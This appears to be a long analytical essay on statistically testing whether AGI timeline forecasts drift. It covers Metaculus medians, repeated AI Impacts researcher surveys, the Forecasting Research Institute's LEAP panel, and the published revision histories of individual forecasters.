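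During 2025 the general median moved later by 28 months, from July 2031 to November 2033, as reported by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. A tester who started in February 2025, when the median was April 2030, would find a delay of 43 months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) attributed the change in opinion mainly to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved greatly at math and coding but not at tasks such as booking a flight. Analysts also realized that most of the improvement had come from giving the models more time to think, which companies could not keep increasing as quickly because they didn't have enough chips.

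In 2026 the general median moved earlier again, mostly after June. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, dated the change in mood to December 2025, when programmers discovered how much Claude Opus 4.5 could do on its own. But the general median was September 2032 in March (Longterm Wiki, *Metaculus AGI Question*) and still February 2033 in June (Metaculus). By October it had moved 27 months earlier, and the latest Metaculus figure is another seven months earlier.

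The delay could mean that Metaculus forecasters were slow, or that they read the question carefully, because a coding agent provides little evidence about when a robot will be able to assemble a model car. Wiblin also noted that an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI had risen quickly and steadily since September 2024. The Metaculus median changed direction twice during that period, so forecasters must have been responding to something besides the index's rate of progress. It might have been mood, or it might have been real information about costs and usefulness.

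### A few jumps

To test the average revision over the whole record, a tester can compare the net change in the median with the amount of movement along the way. If revisions are independent and average zero, the variance of their total is the sum of their variances, and each squared revision is an estimate of one of those. A rough test statistic is therefore

z = (last median − first median) / √(sum of squared revisions)

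This allows for uneven gaps between readings.

For the weak question, the eleven revisions in years are −18.0, +10.8, −6.8, −8.2, −2.4, +0.6, +1.3, 0.0, +0.5, +0.7 and −0.8. They add up to −22.3, and their squares add up to 563:

z = −22.3 / √563 = −22.3 / 23.7 = −0.94

For the general question, the net change is −39.7 years and the sum of squares is 780:

z = −39.7 / √780 = −39.7 / 27.9 = −1.42

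If the hazard is constant, the medians should also have moved one year later each year, so they departed from the benchmark by about −29 and −46 years, and the test statistics become −1.2 and −1.6. None of these statistics reaches the usual threshold of −1.96, even though the general median moved 40 years earlier in about six years.

The result is weak because the record consists of a few large jumps. On the general question, the four revisions between 2020 and March 2023 contribute 760 of the 780 squared years. The ten revisions since then contribute less than 3%, although they cover more than half of the period. The median on the weak question moved two months in almost four years, from 30 October 2027 in December 2022 to 3 September 2027 in October 2026. A commenter on Leong's post made a similar point in 2023. Someone had fitted a straight line to the series, and the commenter said that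 one steep revision in early 2022 followed by a fairly flat stretch would fit the data too.

The regression on the last revision depends just as heavily on a few numbers. Without a constant, its slope for the general question is

b = 49.5 / 779 = +0.06

If the tester leaves out the 2020 figure and starts in spring 2022, the slope becomes

b = −213 / 623 = −0.34

The first version suggests no momentum and the second suggests that forecasters overreact, but they differ only in one early reading. The readings are also unevenly spaced, and some are only approximate.

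Measuring revisions in calendar years makes the recent ones look smaller than they are. A median may move from 2057 to 2036 with only a modest change in the probability of AGI by 2030, but a move from 2033 to 2030 requires a large change. Four of the pages give quartiles as well as medians, so they can be used for the better test, which tracks the probability of AGI by a fixed date. A natural choice is 4 April 2030, because the February 2025 forecast gave exactly a 50% chance of general AI by then.

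A tester can estimate the later probabilities from the quartiles by assuming that probability is spread evenly between adjacent quartiles. In October 2026, for example, the lower quartile was 26 March 2028 and the median was 8 November 2030, 957 days later. The deadline, 4 April 2030, falls 739 days after the lower quartile, so the estimated probability is 25% + (739/957) × 25%, or about 44%.

The benchmark also depends on the chance that AGI would arrive before the next forecast. In February 2025, the lower quartile was 20 months away, which implies about an 11% chance of arrival by the end of October. If AGI had not arrived by then, the expected probability in October was (50 − 11)/(100 − 11), or 44%.

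| Forecast | Chance of general AI by 4 April 2030 | Expected if AGI had not arrived | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 50% | | |
| October 2025 | 33% | 44% | −11 points |
| June 2026 | 32% | 29% | +3 points |
| October 2026 | 44% | 30% | +14 points |

The average difference is +2 points with a standard error of 7, so the test detects no drift, but with three revisions it could have detected only a very large one. The movement test is no more informative. The squared revisions sum to 0.043 and uncertainty fell by 0.004, so excess movement is about +0.04, which is far too small to support a conclusion from a single question.

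Forecasters became more optimistic between February 2025 and October 2026, even though the general median moved later, from April 2030 to November 2030. The first forecast gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by about October 2026. If the only news had been that AGI had not arrived, the new median should have been the old 62.5th percentile, around April 2034. The actual median was more than three years earlier.

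Ordinary news could also explain a jump as large as the one in 2026. In June the forecast gave about a 36% chance of general AI by 8 November 2030. By October that date was the new median, so the chance had risen to 50%. A rational forecaster in June could have seen up to a 71% chance of news that would cause this rise, which is twice the June figure before rounding.

### A median date that passed

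In mid-2023, the median forecast for Metaculus's weak AGI question was January 2026. That date passed without Metaculus resolving the question, and by June 2026 the median had moved about two and a half years later, to June 2028.

Most of this shift to a later date follows from AGI not having arrived yet. Once a forecast's median date passes without AGI, half of its probability is ruled out, and the median of what remains is the original 75th percentile. The mid-2023 quartiles aren't available, but in July 2025 Metaculus had an upper quartile of May 2030, three years after the median. If the 2023 forecast had a similar spread, its 75th percentile was around January 2029. The later forecast date of June 2028 was therefore slightly earlier than the passage of time alone would have made it.

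The same is true over the shorter period from July 2025 to October 2026. The July forecast gave about a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by mid-October 2026. Since it had not, the new median should have been the old 70th percentile, in the second half of 2029. The published median was September 2027. Even the corrected date, which leaves out the probability on past dates, is about a year earlier than the benchmark.

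The question's wording makes it harder to tell what the forecasters were learning. Developers don't usually publish enough about their training data for anyone to count the SAT exams in it, and they have little reason to train a leading chatbot to play *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours. The date therefore depends both on what AI could do and on whether someone builds and tests a system that meets every condition.

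A forecaster who realizes that the tests might never be completed can move their date a long way without changing their mind about AI. Suppose someone's forecast for the underlying abilities matches the July 2025 distribution, and they then decide there is a 30% chance that nobody will ever complete the tests. Their median for the question moves to the 71st percentile of the original forecast, because 71% of the remaining 70% is about 50%. That is late 2029, more than two years after the original median.

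A strict question can stay open long after most people think the event has happened, but loosening it may leave no clear answer. Bettors saw this problem in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market that opened when the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. One bettor bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a single system. The market itself would settle on whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, and another bettor rejected that criterion, saying the experts would be biased.

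The wording of the criteria matters more to a test of drift than to a reader who wants only a rough date. If forecasters gradually realized how strict the criteria were, their revisions would look like lengthening AGI timelines. If they ignored the criteria and forecast their own idea of AGI, the passing dates are weak evidence of whether they were wrong.

### Who is forecasting

The community prediction can also change because different people take part. The Decoder reported that the number of forecasters on the weak question grew from about 20 to 747 between early 2020 and mid-2023. With 20 forecasters, the newest five carry more than half the weight. The fall from 2050 to 2032 in the first year might therefore reflect the views of a few people.

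The clearest case is from April 2022, when a commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* noticed that 60 people had joined the question within a few days, an increase of about 20%. They suspected that new papers, alarm on LessWrong and a popular blog had drawn attention to the question.

This influx increased the number of forecasters by only about 20%, from about 300 to 360, but the weighting greatly magnified its effect on the median. If none of the original 300 revised their forecasts in those days, the 60 newcomers had 83% of the total weight, and their arrival alone could have lowered the median by six years.

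That would not make the new forecast worse. Newcomers may know more than the people who forecast in 2020 and never came back. But the proof that revisions average zero applies to one person's beliefs, not to a group whose members change. A tester with access to individual forecasts could follow only the people who forecast both before and after the jump. If their dates hardly moved, the jump came from new members.

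### Evidence from other Metaculus questions

The AGI questions provide so few independent revisions that it helps to look at Metaculus forecasts in general. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, by the forecaster SimonM, uses about 1,000 yes-or-no questions to test whether one day's change in the community prediction predicted the next day's change.

Overall, SimonM found mean reversion: a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next. SimonM suspected that this came from noise, since one careless forecast can move an unpopular question until others correct it. Consistent with this, questions with more forecasters showed less mean reversion. On the largest questions, the correlation between one day's change and the next was slightly positive, perhaps 0.1, estimated by eye.

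SimonM then measured changes over longer intervals and used a regression to estimate the correlation for a popular question. Forecasts showed slight momentum over one day but, if anything, reverted a little over two. SimonM was not fully convinced that the one-day momentum was real.

The low correlation is good evidence against one simple complaint about Metaculus. A correlation of 0.1 means that a one-point rise today predicts a further rise of a tenth of a point tomorrow. This effect is too small and brief to explain years of movement in the same direction.

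It is much weaker evidence about slow learning. Suppose a community closes 0.5% of the gap between its forecast and the evidence each day, so half of any news takes about 140 days to appear in the forecast. The genuine daily changes would be tiny, but each would be almost the same as the last, with a correlation of 0.995. If the noise in each daily reading has the same variance as these changes, the measured correlation is

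(0.995 − 1) / (1 + 2) ≈ 0

Testing only daily changes would not reveal that the forecast was months behind. An AGI forecast could easily lag like this, because nothing forces people to return to a question that won't close until 2199. SimonM also warned that the result might not apply to a given question.

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) applied the movement test to a larger set of 5,335 questions, 199 of them about AI. It used only forecasts from the second half of the time each question was open, to avoid the unreliable early ones.

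| | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement | 0.0238 | 0.0219 |
| Average fall in uncertainty | 0.0191 | 0.0144 |
| Movement relative to the benchmark | 25% too high | 52% too high |
| Average z-score per question | −0.007 | +0.105 |

Grilo found no grounds to reject rational updating, because the average p-value was above 0.4. But averaging p-values is a poor way to combine thousands of tests, because many small departures in the same direction can add up to strong evidence. If the questions were independent, multiplying the average z-score by the square root of their number would give a combined z-score of −0.5 for all questions and +1.5 for AI questions. Neither is significant, so Grilo's conclusion still holds, though the AI result is closer to significance than one would expect from the average p-value.

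One study found mean reversion and the other found somewhat too much movement, both of which noise would produce. Neither found the persistent momentum that critics of AGI forecasts usually have in mind.

However, Metaculus has only a short track record over the relevant time range. Grilo found only eight questions with forecasts made five years before they resolved. The community's Brier score was 0.230 on AI questions, compared with 0.151 on all questions and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

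### Linked questions that disagree

Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* found that this question defines superintelligent AI the same way as general AI. The forecast interval should therefore be roughly comparable to the gap between the forecast dates for weak AGI and general AI, but it has usually been much shorter.

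| | Gap between the two medians | Median of the linked question |
|---|---|---|
| When the general median was 2038 | 11 years | about 10 months |
| When the general median was January 2031 | 57 months | 26 months |
| October 2025 | 68 months | 33 months |
| October 2026 | 38 months | 28 months |

The oldest comparison comes from the discussion of *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, where a commenter complained that people had pointed out the inconsistency at least twice and nobody had corrected it. Traders on a betting exchange could profit from correcting such an inconsistency, but on Metaculus people have to notice it and care enough to revise their forecasts.

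The questions also have different groups of forecasters. In October 2026, the linked question had 357 forecasters, while the two AGI questions had about 1,800 and 1,900. Some people may have changed one answer and forgotten to update another.

But some disagreement is possible even if every forecaster is consistent, because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between medians. Suppose three futures are equally likely:

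| | Weak AGI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Future B | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| Future C | 2035 | 2037 | 2 years |
| Median | 2030 | 2037 | 2 years |

The median forecasts for the two dates are seven years apart, but the median forecast for the gap between them is two years. Proving an inconsistency would require the forecasters' joint beliefs about both dates, which Metaculus does not collect.

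The linked question may still have contained useful information. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the gap between the AGI medians shrank by 30 months, while the linked answer fell by only five months. The AGI forecasts moved toward the linked one, as they also did between the first two rows of the table. Someone who trusted the linked question would have expected the gap to shrink in all three periods, and would have been wrong only between the second row and October 2025, when it grew by 11 months.

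## Testing surveys that ask different researchers each time

Newcomers can move the Metaculus median, but many earlier forecasters stay on the question. Most surveys of AI researchers, by contrast, draw a fresh sample each time, a design statisticians call a repeated cross-section. These surveys can show that opinion in the field has changed, but they can't directly test whether researchers revise their forecasts rationally.

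### Change of mind and change of people

Let A be the people who answered the first wave of a survey and B the people who answered the second. Write A₁ for A's average answer in the first wave and B₂ for B's average answer in the second. Write A₂ for the average that A would have given if the organizers had asked them again at the time of the second wave. Then

B₂ − A₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (B₂ − A₂)

The first bracket is the average change of mind, and the second is the change in who answered. The organizers observe A₁ and B₂ but not A₂, so they can't tell how much each bracket contributed.

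Suppose every researcher in a field holds one of four views about when AGI will arrive, and nobody changes their mind. Between two surveys, progress attracts many students who expect AGI soon, and they start to publish.

| Forecast date | Share of first wave | Share of second wave |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 20% | 40% |
| 2047 | 25% | 25% |
| 2060 | 20% | 15% |
| 2090 | 35% | 20% |
| Median | 2060 | 2047 |

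The median moves 13 years earlier although nobody has revised a forecast. If the newcomers were unusually skeptical, they could instead hide a real change in everyone else's forecasts.

The equation holds exactly for means, such as the mean probability that respondents give to AGI by 2040, but only roughly for medians. This is one reason to test the mean probability for a fixed year. Another is that if no respondent can expect their own probability to change, the mean for a fixed group has no expected change either, but the median may have one.

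### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of this kind. It asks researchers who recently published in leading machine-learning venues about two milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines the first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labor, is the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

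| Wave | Venues | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 2061 | after 2120 |
| June–August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | Those two and four more | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all of the 2016 questions word for word. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people in 2023 and 15% responded, a somewhat lower rate than in 2016. It paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be much more likely to take part.

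The HLMI date moved one year earlier over six years, then 13 years earlier over the fourteen months that AI Impacts counts between the last two waves, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Even the one-year change needs explaining, because six years without HLMI should have moved the date later, by six years if the hazard is constant. Either researchers saw some encouraging news before 2022 or the new respondents were more optimistic than the old ones.

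The later jump could have happened without anybody updating badly. The 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A year later, the 50% date had moved to 2047. A straight line between the two 2022 points gives about a 33% chance by that date. Under the doubling rule for medians, a single forecaster who made this revision correctly could have given the news behind it a probability of up to 66% beforehand.

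Two revisions are also far too few to test for drift. By chance alone, two revisions point the same way half the time, and three would do so a quarter of the time. The rough test statistic used for Metaculus is −14/√(1² + 13²), or −1.07, here. With two revisions, its absolute value cannot exceed √2, or 1.41, however far the date moves. Reaching the usual threshold of 1.96 takes at least four revisions, and therefore five waves, and with only four the revisions must be almost equal.

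Answers about narrower tasks moved much less than answers about HLMI. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and on average they moved one year earlier. Even if the tasks were independent, which they are not, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left less room for large changes. But the wait for a typical task probably also fell by a much smaller proportion than the wait for HLMI, which fell by more than a third. Researchers don't seem to work out their HLMI date from their dates for particular tasks.

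A fourth wave, in December 2024, covered more than 1,000 researchers, and AI Impacts published it in 2026. Todd reports a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem like a Millennium Prize problem. In 2023 the aggregate answer to a similar question was 27 years, or about 2050. If AI Impacts calculated both figures the same way, this date moved later while the AI industry was advancing quickly. A change in one milestone's date doesn't show how the HLMI date changed, but it is a reason not to assume that every survey date has moved earlier since 2023.

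In November, Sandle (2026) reported on another survey of researchers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is an opinion about policy, which people can adopt without changing their forecasts.

### Every task and every occupation

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. But in the 2023 survey, the 50% date for full automation was 69 years later than the 50% date for HLMI, and in both earlier waves the gap was more than 60 years. AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so a difference between the groups of respondents is unlikely to explain the gap.

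Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that machines would take over late. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

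Others may have considered adoption, even though the survey told them to consider only feasibility. This is an easy mistake to make. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Whatever the reason, the date differed five times as much between the two wordings of the milestone as it did over the 14 months from 2022 to 2023. A tester therefore can't validly compare an HLMI date from one wave with a full-automation date from another. Together, the two questions can still show whether a change depends on one wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait fell by a little over a third on both questions, from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for full automation, even though the HLMI date moved 13 years and the full-automation date moved 48.

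Grace and colleagues also tested the change in the full-automation date among people who had answered in the same format, and found it statistically significant (p = 0.0052). This is good evidence that the 2023 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2022 respondents, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from people changing their minds, or whether anybody could have predicted it.

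### Wording, curves and averages

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents in how many years a milestone will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible (the "fixed-probabilities" version). It asks the other half how likely the milestone is to be feasible within, say, 10, 20 or 40 years (the "fixed-years" version).

In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away for people who gave dates and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities, although the two kinds of answer should describe the same belief. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers, which also differ. The median respondent who gave dates put a 50% chance on HLMI within 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at 30%.

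A survey that used one format in its first wave and the other in its second could therefore show a 17-year change even if researchers' views stayed the same. AI Impacts avoids this by giving both formats equal weight in every wave. The longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is still shorter than the combined 37 years that AI Impacts first calculated for 2022, so a change of format alone would not explain the whole shift between those years.

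Each respondent gives only three points, and AI Impacts turns them into a full probability distribution by fitting a gamma curve, a skewed curve with two adjustable parameters. A tester who wants the probability for a fixed calendar year needs a step like this, because "within 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the 2023 survey, so the raw percentages aren't directly comparable. Organizers could avoid this by asking about the same calendar years in every survey.

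A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can match two of the three points exactly but often misses the third. Adamczewski shows an example in which a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curve with a flexible one that passes through all three points. This made little difference to the aggregate, because the individual errors mostly cancelled out.

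The choice of average matters much more. Averaging the dates themselves doesn't work, because a few enormous answers raised the mean for a 50% chance of full automation to 784,000 years. AI Impacts instead averages the probabilities for each year and finds the date when the mean reaches 50%. Adamczewski prefers the median probability for each year, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

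Suppose seven of ten respondents give AGI a 2% chance by 2040 and the other three give it 90%. The mean is 28% and the median is 2%. If someone who says 90% replaces one skeptic in the next wave, the mean rises to 37% and the median stays at 2%. The mean reflects changes in a minority with extreme forecasts, but the median doesn't reflect them until that minority is nearly half the sample. The mean can also miss changes that the median shows.

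Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one estimate. With the median and the flexible curves, this estimate gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. AI Impacts' method, applied to HLMI alone, gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the same probabilities. The two 50% dates come from the same survey but are 26 years apart, twice the change between the 2022 and 2023 waves.

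Waves can still be compared as long as the tester analyzes all of them in the same way. AI Impacts originally reported an HLMI date of 2059 for the 2022 survey, but later changes to its code and data cleaning moved the date to 2060. That one-year correction is as large as the whole change in the date between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

### Limiting the effect of who answered

A tester can remove part of the composition effect by reweighting. The procedure is to split respondents into groups, take each group's average answer in the second wave, and combine these averages using the groups' shares in the first wave:

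reweighted average = Σ (first-wave share of group) × (second-wave answer of group)

For example, in 2023, respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. If they made up 30% of one wave and 50% of the next, reweighting the second wave to the 30% share would move its average date about 2.2 years later.

Even if the share had gone from zero to 100%, the average would have moved by only 11 years, less than the 13 observed. So where people studied can't explain the whole change unless the gap between the groups was much larger in 2022.

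Differences in response rates have a similar but smaller effect. AI Impacts found that researchers who studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person it contacted. If they were 40% of the people contacted, they would be about 34% of respondents, and correcting this would move the date earlier by less than a year. People who care about AI's effects on society may also be overrepresented. About 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If they expected HLMI 20 years earlier than everyone else, excluding them would move the average date about two years later.

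Reweighting can correct only for traits the organizers recorded. People who entered the field because ChatGPT impressed them may expect HLMI sooner than colleagues with the same education, employer and number of publications.

Testers can also restrict both waves to the same venues. This matters for 2023, when AI Impacts added four venues to the original two. Suppose authors from the new venues made up half of the sample, and authors from the old ones had given the same dates as in 2022. Those from the new venues would have had to give dates 26 years earlier on average to produce a 13-year change. Grace and colleagues found that the wider selection had no notable effect on opinion. But a conference's authors still change from year to year, especially in a fast-growing field.

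Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the limits are very wide. If 15% of the people contacted responded and half of the respondents expect HLMI before some date, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. To narrow this range, a tester has to assume something about how much the nonrespondents could differ from the respondents, and should state that assumption.

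Comparing whole distributions also shows which part of the forecast moved. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the 10% date moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027. For full automation, the 2023 survey had an earlier 50% date than the 2016 survey but a later 10% date. The spread of individual answers can also help show whether researchers revised their forecasts or new researchers joined the sample. If everyone revises a little, all the answers should shift in the same direction. If a new group joins, answers should cluster around that group's view while the rest keep their old pattern. Neither sign is conclusive, since a minority of existing researchers could also have changed their minds a lot.

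### Asking the same researchers again

The only way to observe A₂ is to survey the people in A again. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) did this in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In late 2019, they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 usable answers to the same people's 2016 answers. They asked this panel about HLMI in the original wording.

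The panel's 50% date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. At the same time, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a fresh sample of conference authors, whose date was 2060. They recalculated the full 2016 sample's date with their own method and got 2058. The fresh sample therefore suggested a change of two years, and the panel suggested a change of 14. In terms of the decomposition,

+2 = (+14) + (−12)

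Taken literally, the −12 means that researchers had become much more pessimistic and that more optimistic newcomers had hidden the change. But the −12 also reflects a change in the question. Respondents in the fresh sample predicted when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is an easier milestone than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. An easier milestone should have an earlier date, so the stable result near 2060 may hide a move toward longer timelines.

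The change in the panel was not statistically significant, because the panel had only 49 people and their answers varied widely. A little over three years without HLMI would have justified moving the forecast date back by about three years under a constant hazard, or by about seven for a forecaster who used Laplace's rule and learned only from HLMI's absence. If the rest of the panel's 14-year delay was real, its members had seen disappointing news about HLMI. Yet researchers became more optimistic about some nearer milestones. The 50% date for AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the fresh sample of 2019.

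Dropout limits what this panel can show. Among the people Zhang and colleagues contacted again, 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia, against 29% of those who did not. That may be why the panel's 2016 date was later than the full sample's. A difference in starting level is harmless by itself, because each person's change is measured from their own first answer. The trouble comes if the people who left would have revised differently. The 49 matched people were 14% of the original 352. Treating the change in the 50% date as an average, the other 303 would have needed to move only 2.3 years earlier for the overall change to be zero:

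(49 × 14) / 303 = 2.3

An average shift of 14 years among the people who stayed could therefore disappear entirely if those who left had become slightly more optimistic.

### A panel that answers every month

A newer panel offers far more chances to see people revise their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel, called LEAP, which is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts. Since the summer of 2025, LEAP has surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters each month, and it also surveys members of the public.

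Most of the panel's monthly surveys ask new questions, so it has produced far fewer revisions than forecasts. It first repeated a question in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The question asks how important AI will be in 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

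| Average expected level in 2040, same people both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This question has an advantage over a median date for testing drift. It is about the world in a fixed year, and its expected level is an average over possible outcomes, so a rational forecaster should expect no change in it on average. The test therefore needs no correction for the passage of time. But the question is about AI's importance, so someone could raise their answer without expecting AGI any sooner.

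The panel also shows individual changes that a cross-section would hide. The average forecast rose only slightly, but of the 264 matched experts and superforecasters, 15% (about 40 people) raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than one. Some of these changes may be noise, but noise should largely cancel in the average. Those shares imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 levels for individual changes, which gives the average a standard error of about 0.05.

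So chance differences in which panelists answered carelessly probably don't explain the rise. But it is one revision in response to nine months of news, so the 264 people don't provide 264 independent tests of whether they could have foreseen it. If the institute repeats the question every nine months, it will take three years to collect four revisions.

The eighth wave also asked about AGI dates, but there were no earlier answers to compare with the new ones. The Forecasting Research Institute counted AI as AGI if it could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance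 by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. To include it, a tester needs the date at which the conditional probability reaches 50/80, or 62.5%, which is about 2057 for the experts. The 2050 date and the 2047 date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey come from different people and use different milestones and conditions, so the three-year gap isn't good evidence that timelines lengthened.

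Small differences in wording can spoil comparisons within LEAP too. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. A reader who checked the underlying report argued that the summary misstated the answers. The eighth wave asked when a rapid scenario would arrive, and a tester should confirm that the exact questions match before treating those answers as an update to the 23%.

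Respondents in the same wave may also have different information, depending on when they answer. METR published a new task-length measurement on 8 May 2026, three days before the eighth wave closed. People who answered in April could not have used it, but some who answered in the last three days may have. Recording the date of each answer would let a tester separate the two groups, though early and late respondents may differ in other ways.

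LEAP's matched averages remove the effect of newcomers, but they describe only people who kept taking part. Those people probably follow AI more closely than those who drop out, so they may react to news faster. Answering questions about AI every month may also change how they think about it. The organizers could measure both effects by asking a fresh sample of similar experts a repeated question at the same time as the panel. The fresh sample would supply B₂, and the panel would supply A₂ for the people who stayed. Zhang and colleagues came close to this design in 2019, but they asked the two groups about different milestones.

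## Testing the revision histories of individual forecasters

Surveys rarely record why respondents changed their answers. Some forecasters publish their reasons and even their models, so a tester can ask whether the forecaster could have made each revision earlier. Each record also covers only one person, so its changes can't come from new respondents, as they can in a survey.

These records also have drawbacks. Daniel Kokotajlo's is among the longest, but it contains only about ten changes in eight years. Forecasters also forget why they changed their forecasts. Eli Lifland, for example, no longer remembers exactly what prompted two revisions reported in 2024.

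Forecasters also tend to publish when there is news, so a tester can mistake the news for the cause of a revision. Ryan Greenblatt's revision of August 2025 appeared just after OpenAI released GPT-5, and a reader suggested that he had overreacted to a single model. Redwood Research (2025) replied that most of the update did not come from GPT-5, whose release was only an occasion to write up the year so far.

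Publishing only after a large change of mind does not create drift if the forecaster reports changes in both directions. But if a forecaster announces only the changes that shorten their timeline, every published revision will point the same way. Regular updates prevent this. The AI Futures Project began aiming for quarterly updates in 2026, which is why it published one in August that reported little change.

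### Milestones that cannot be chained

The forecasters in this section use at least seven milestones:

| Milestone | Used by | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Cotra | AI makes economic growth ten times faster, so the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25 |
| AI research parity | Cotra, Greenblatt | Losing the AI systems would hurt AI research more than losing all the human researchers |
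| Full automation of AI research and development | Greenblatt | Firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5% |
| Superhuman coder | AI Futures Project, 2025 | Similar to the Automated Coder, but somewhat more capable |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project, 2026 | An AGI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project, 2026 | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
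| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI in a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Cotra later warned on the blog Planned Obsolescence that forecasters who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median by changing the definition.

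Joining dates for different milestones into one series can show revisions that the forecaster never made. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was December 2030, and in April his median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028. Combining them would suggest that his forecast had moved two and a half years earlier, but his median for each milestone had moved only about a year and a half.

A tester can't fix this by subtracting the usual gap between the milestones either. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt's medians for AI research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but the median time between the two events is about 1.75 years, given parity before 2035. The difference comes mainly from possible long delays. Suppose automating coding is equally likely to take one, two or nine years, and automating the rest of research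 then takes another one, two or nine, also with equal chances. Each stage has a median of two years, but the median for the total is ten, because five of the nine combinations include at least one nine-year delay. The medians for the two milestones are eight years apart, although the second stage will probably take two years or less.

### Ajeya Cotra

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. This approach is known as biological anchors.

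| Date of forecast | Milestone | Old median | New median | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Transformative AI | 2050 | 2040 | A lower bar for transformative AI, cheaper training, fast progress |
| Spring 2026 | AI research parity | None | Early 2030 | A new set of milestones |
| Spring 2026 | AI production parity | None | Mid-2032 | A new set of milestones |

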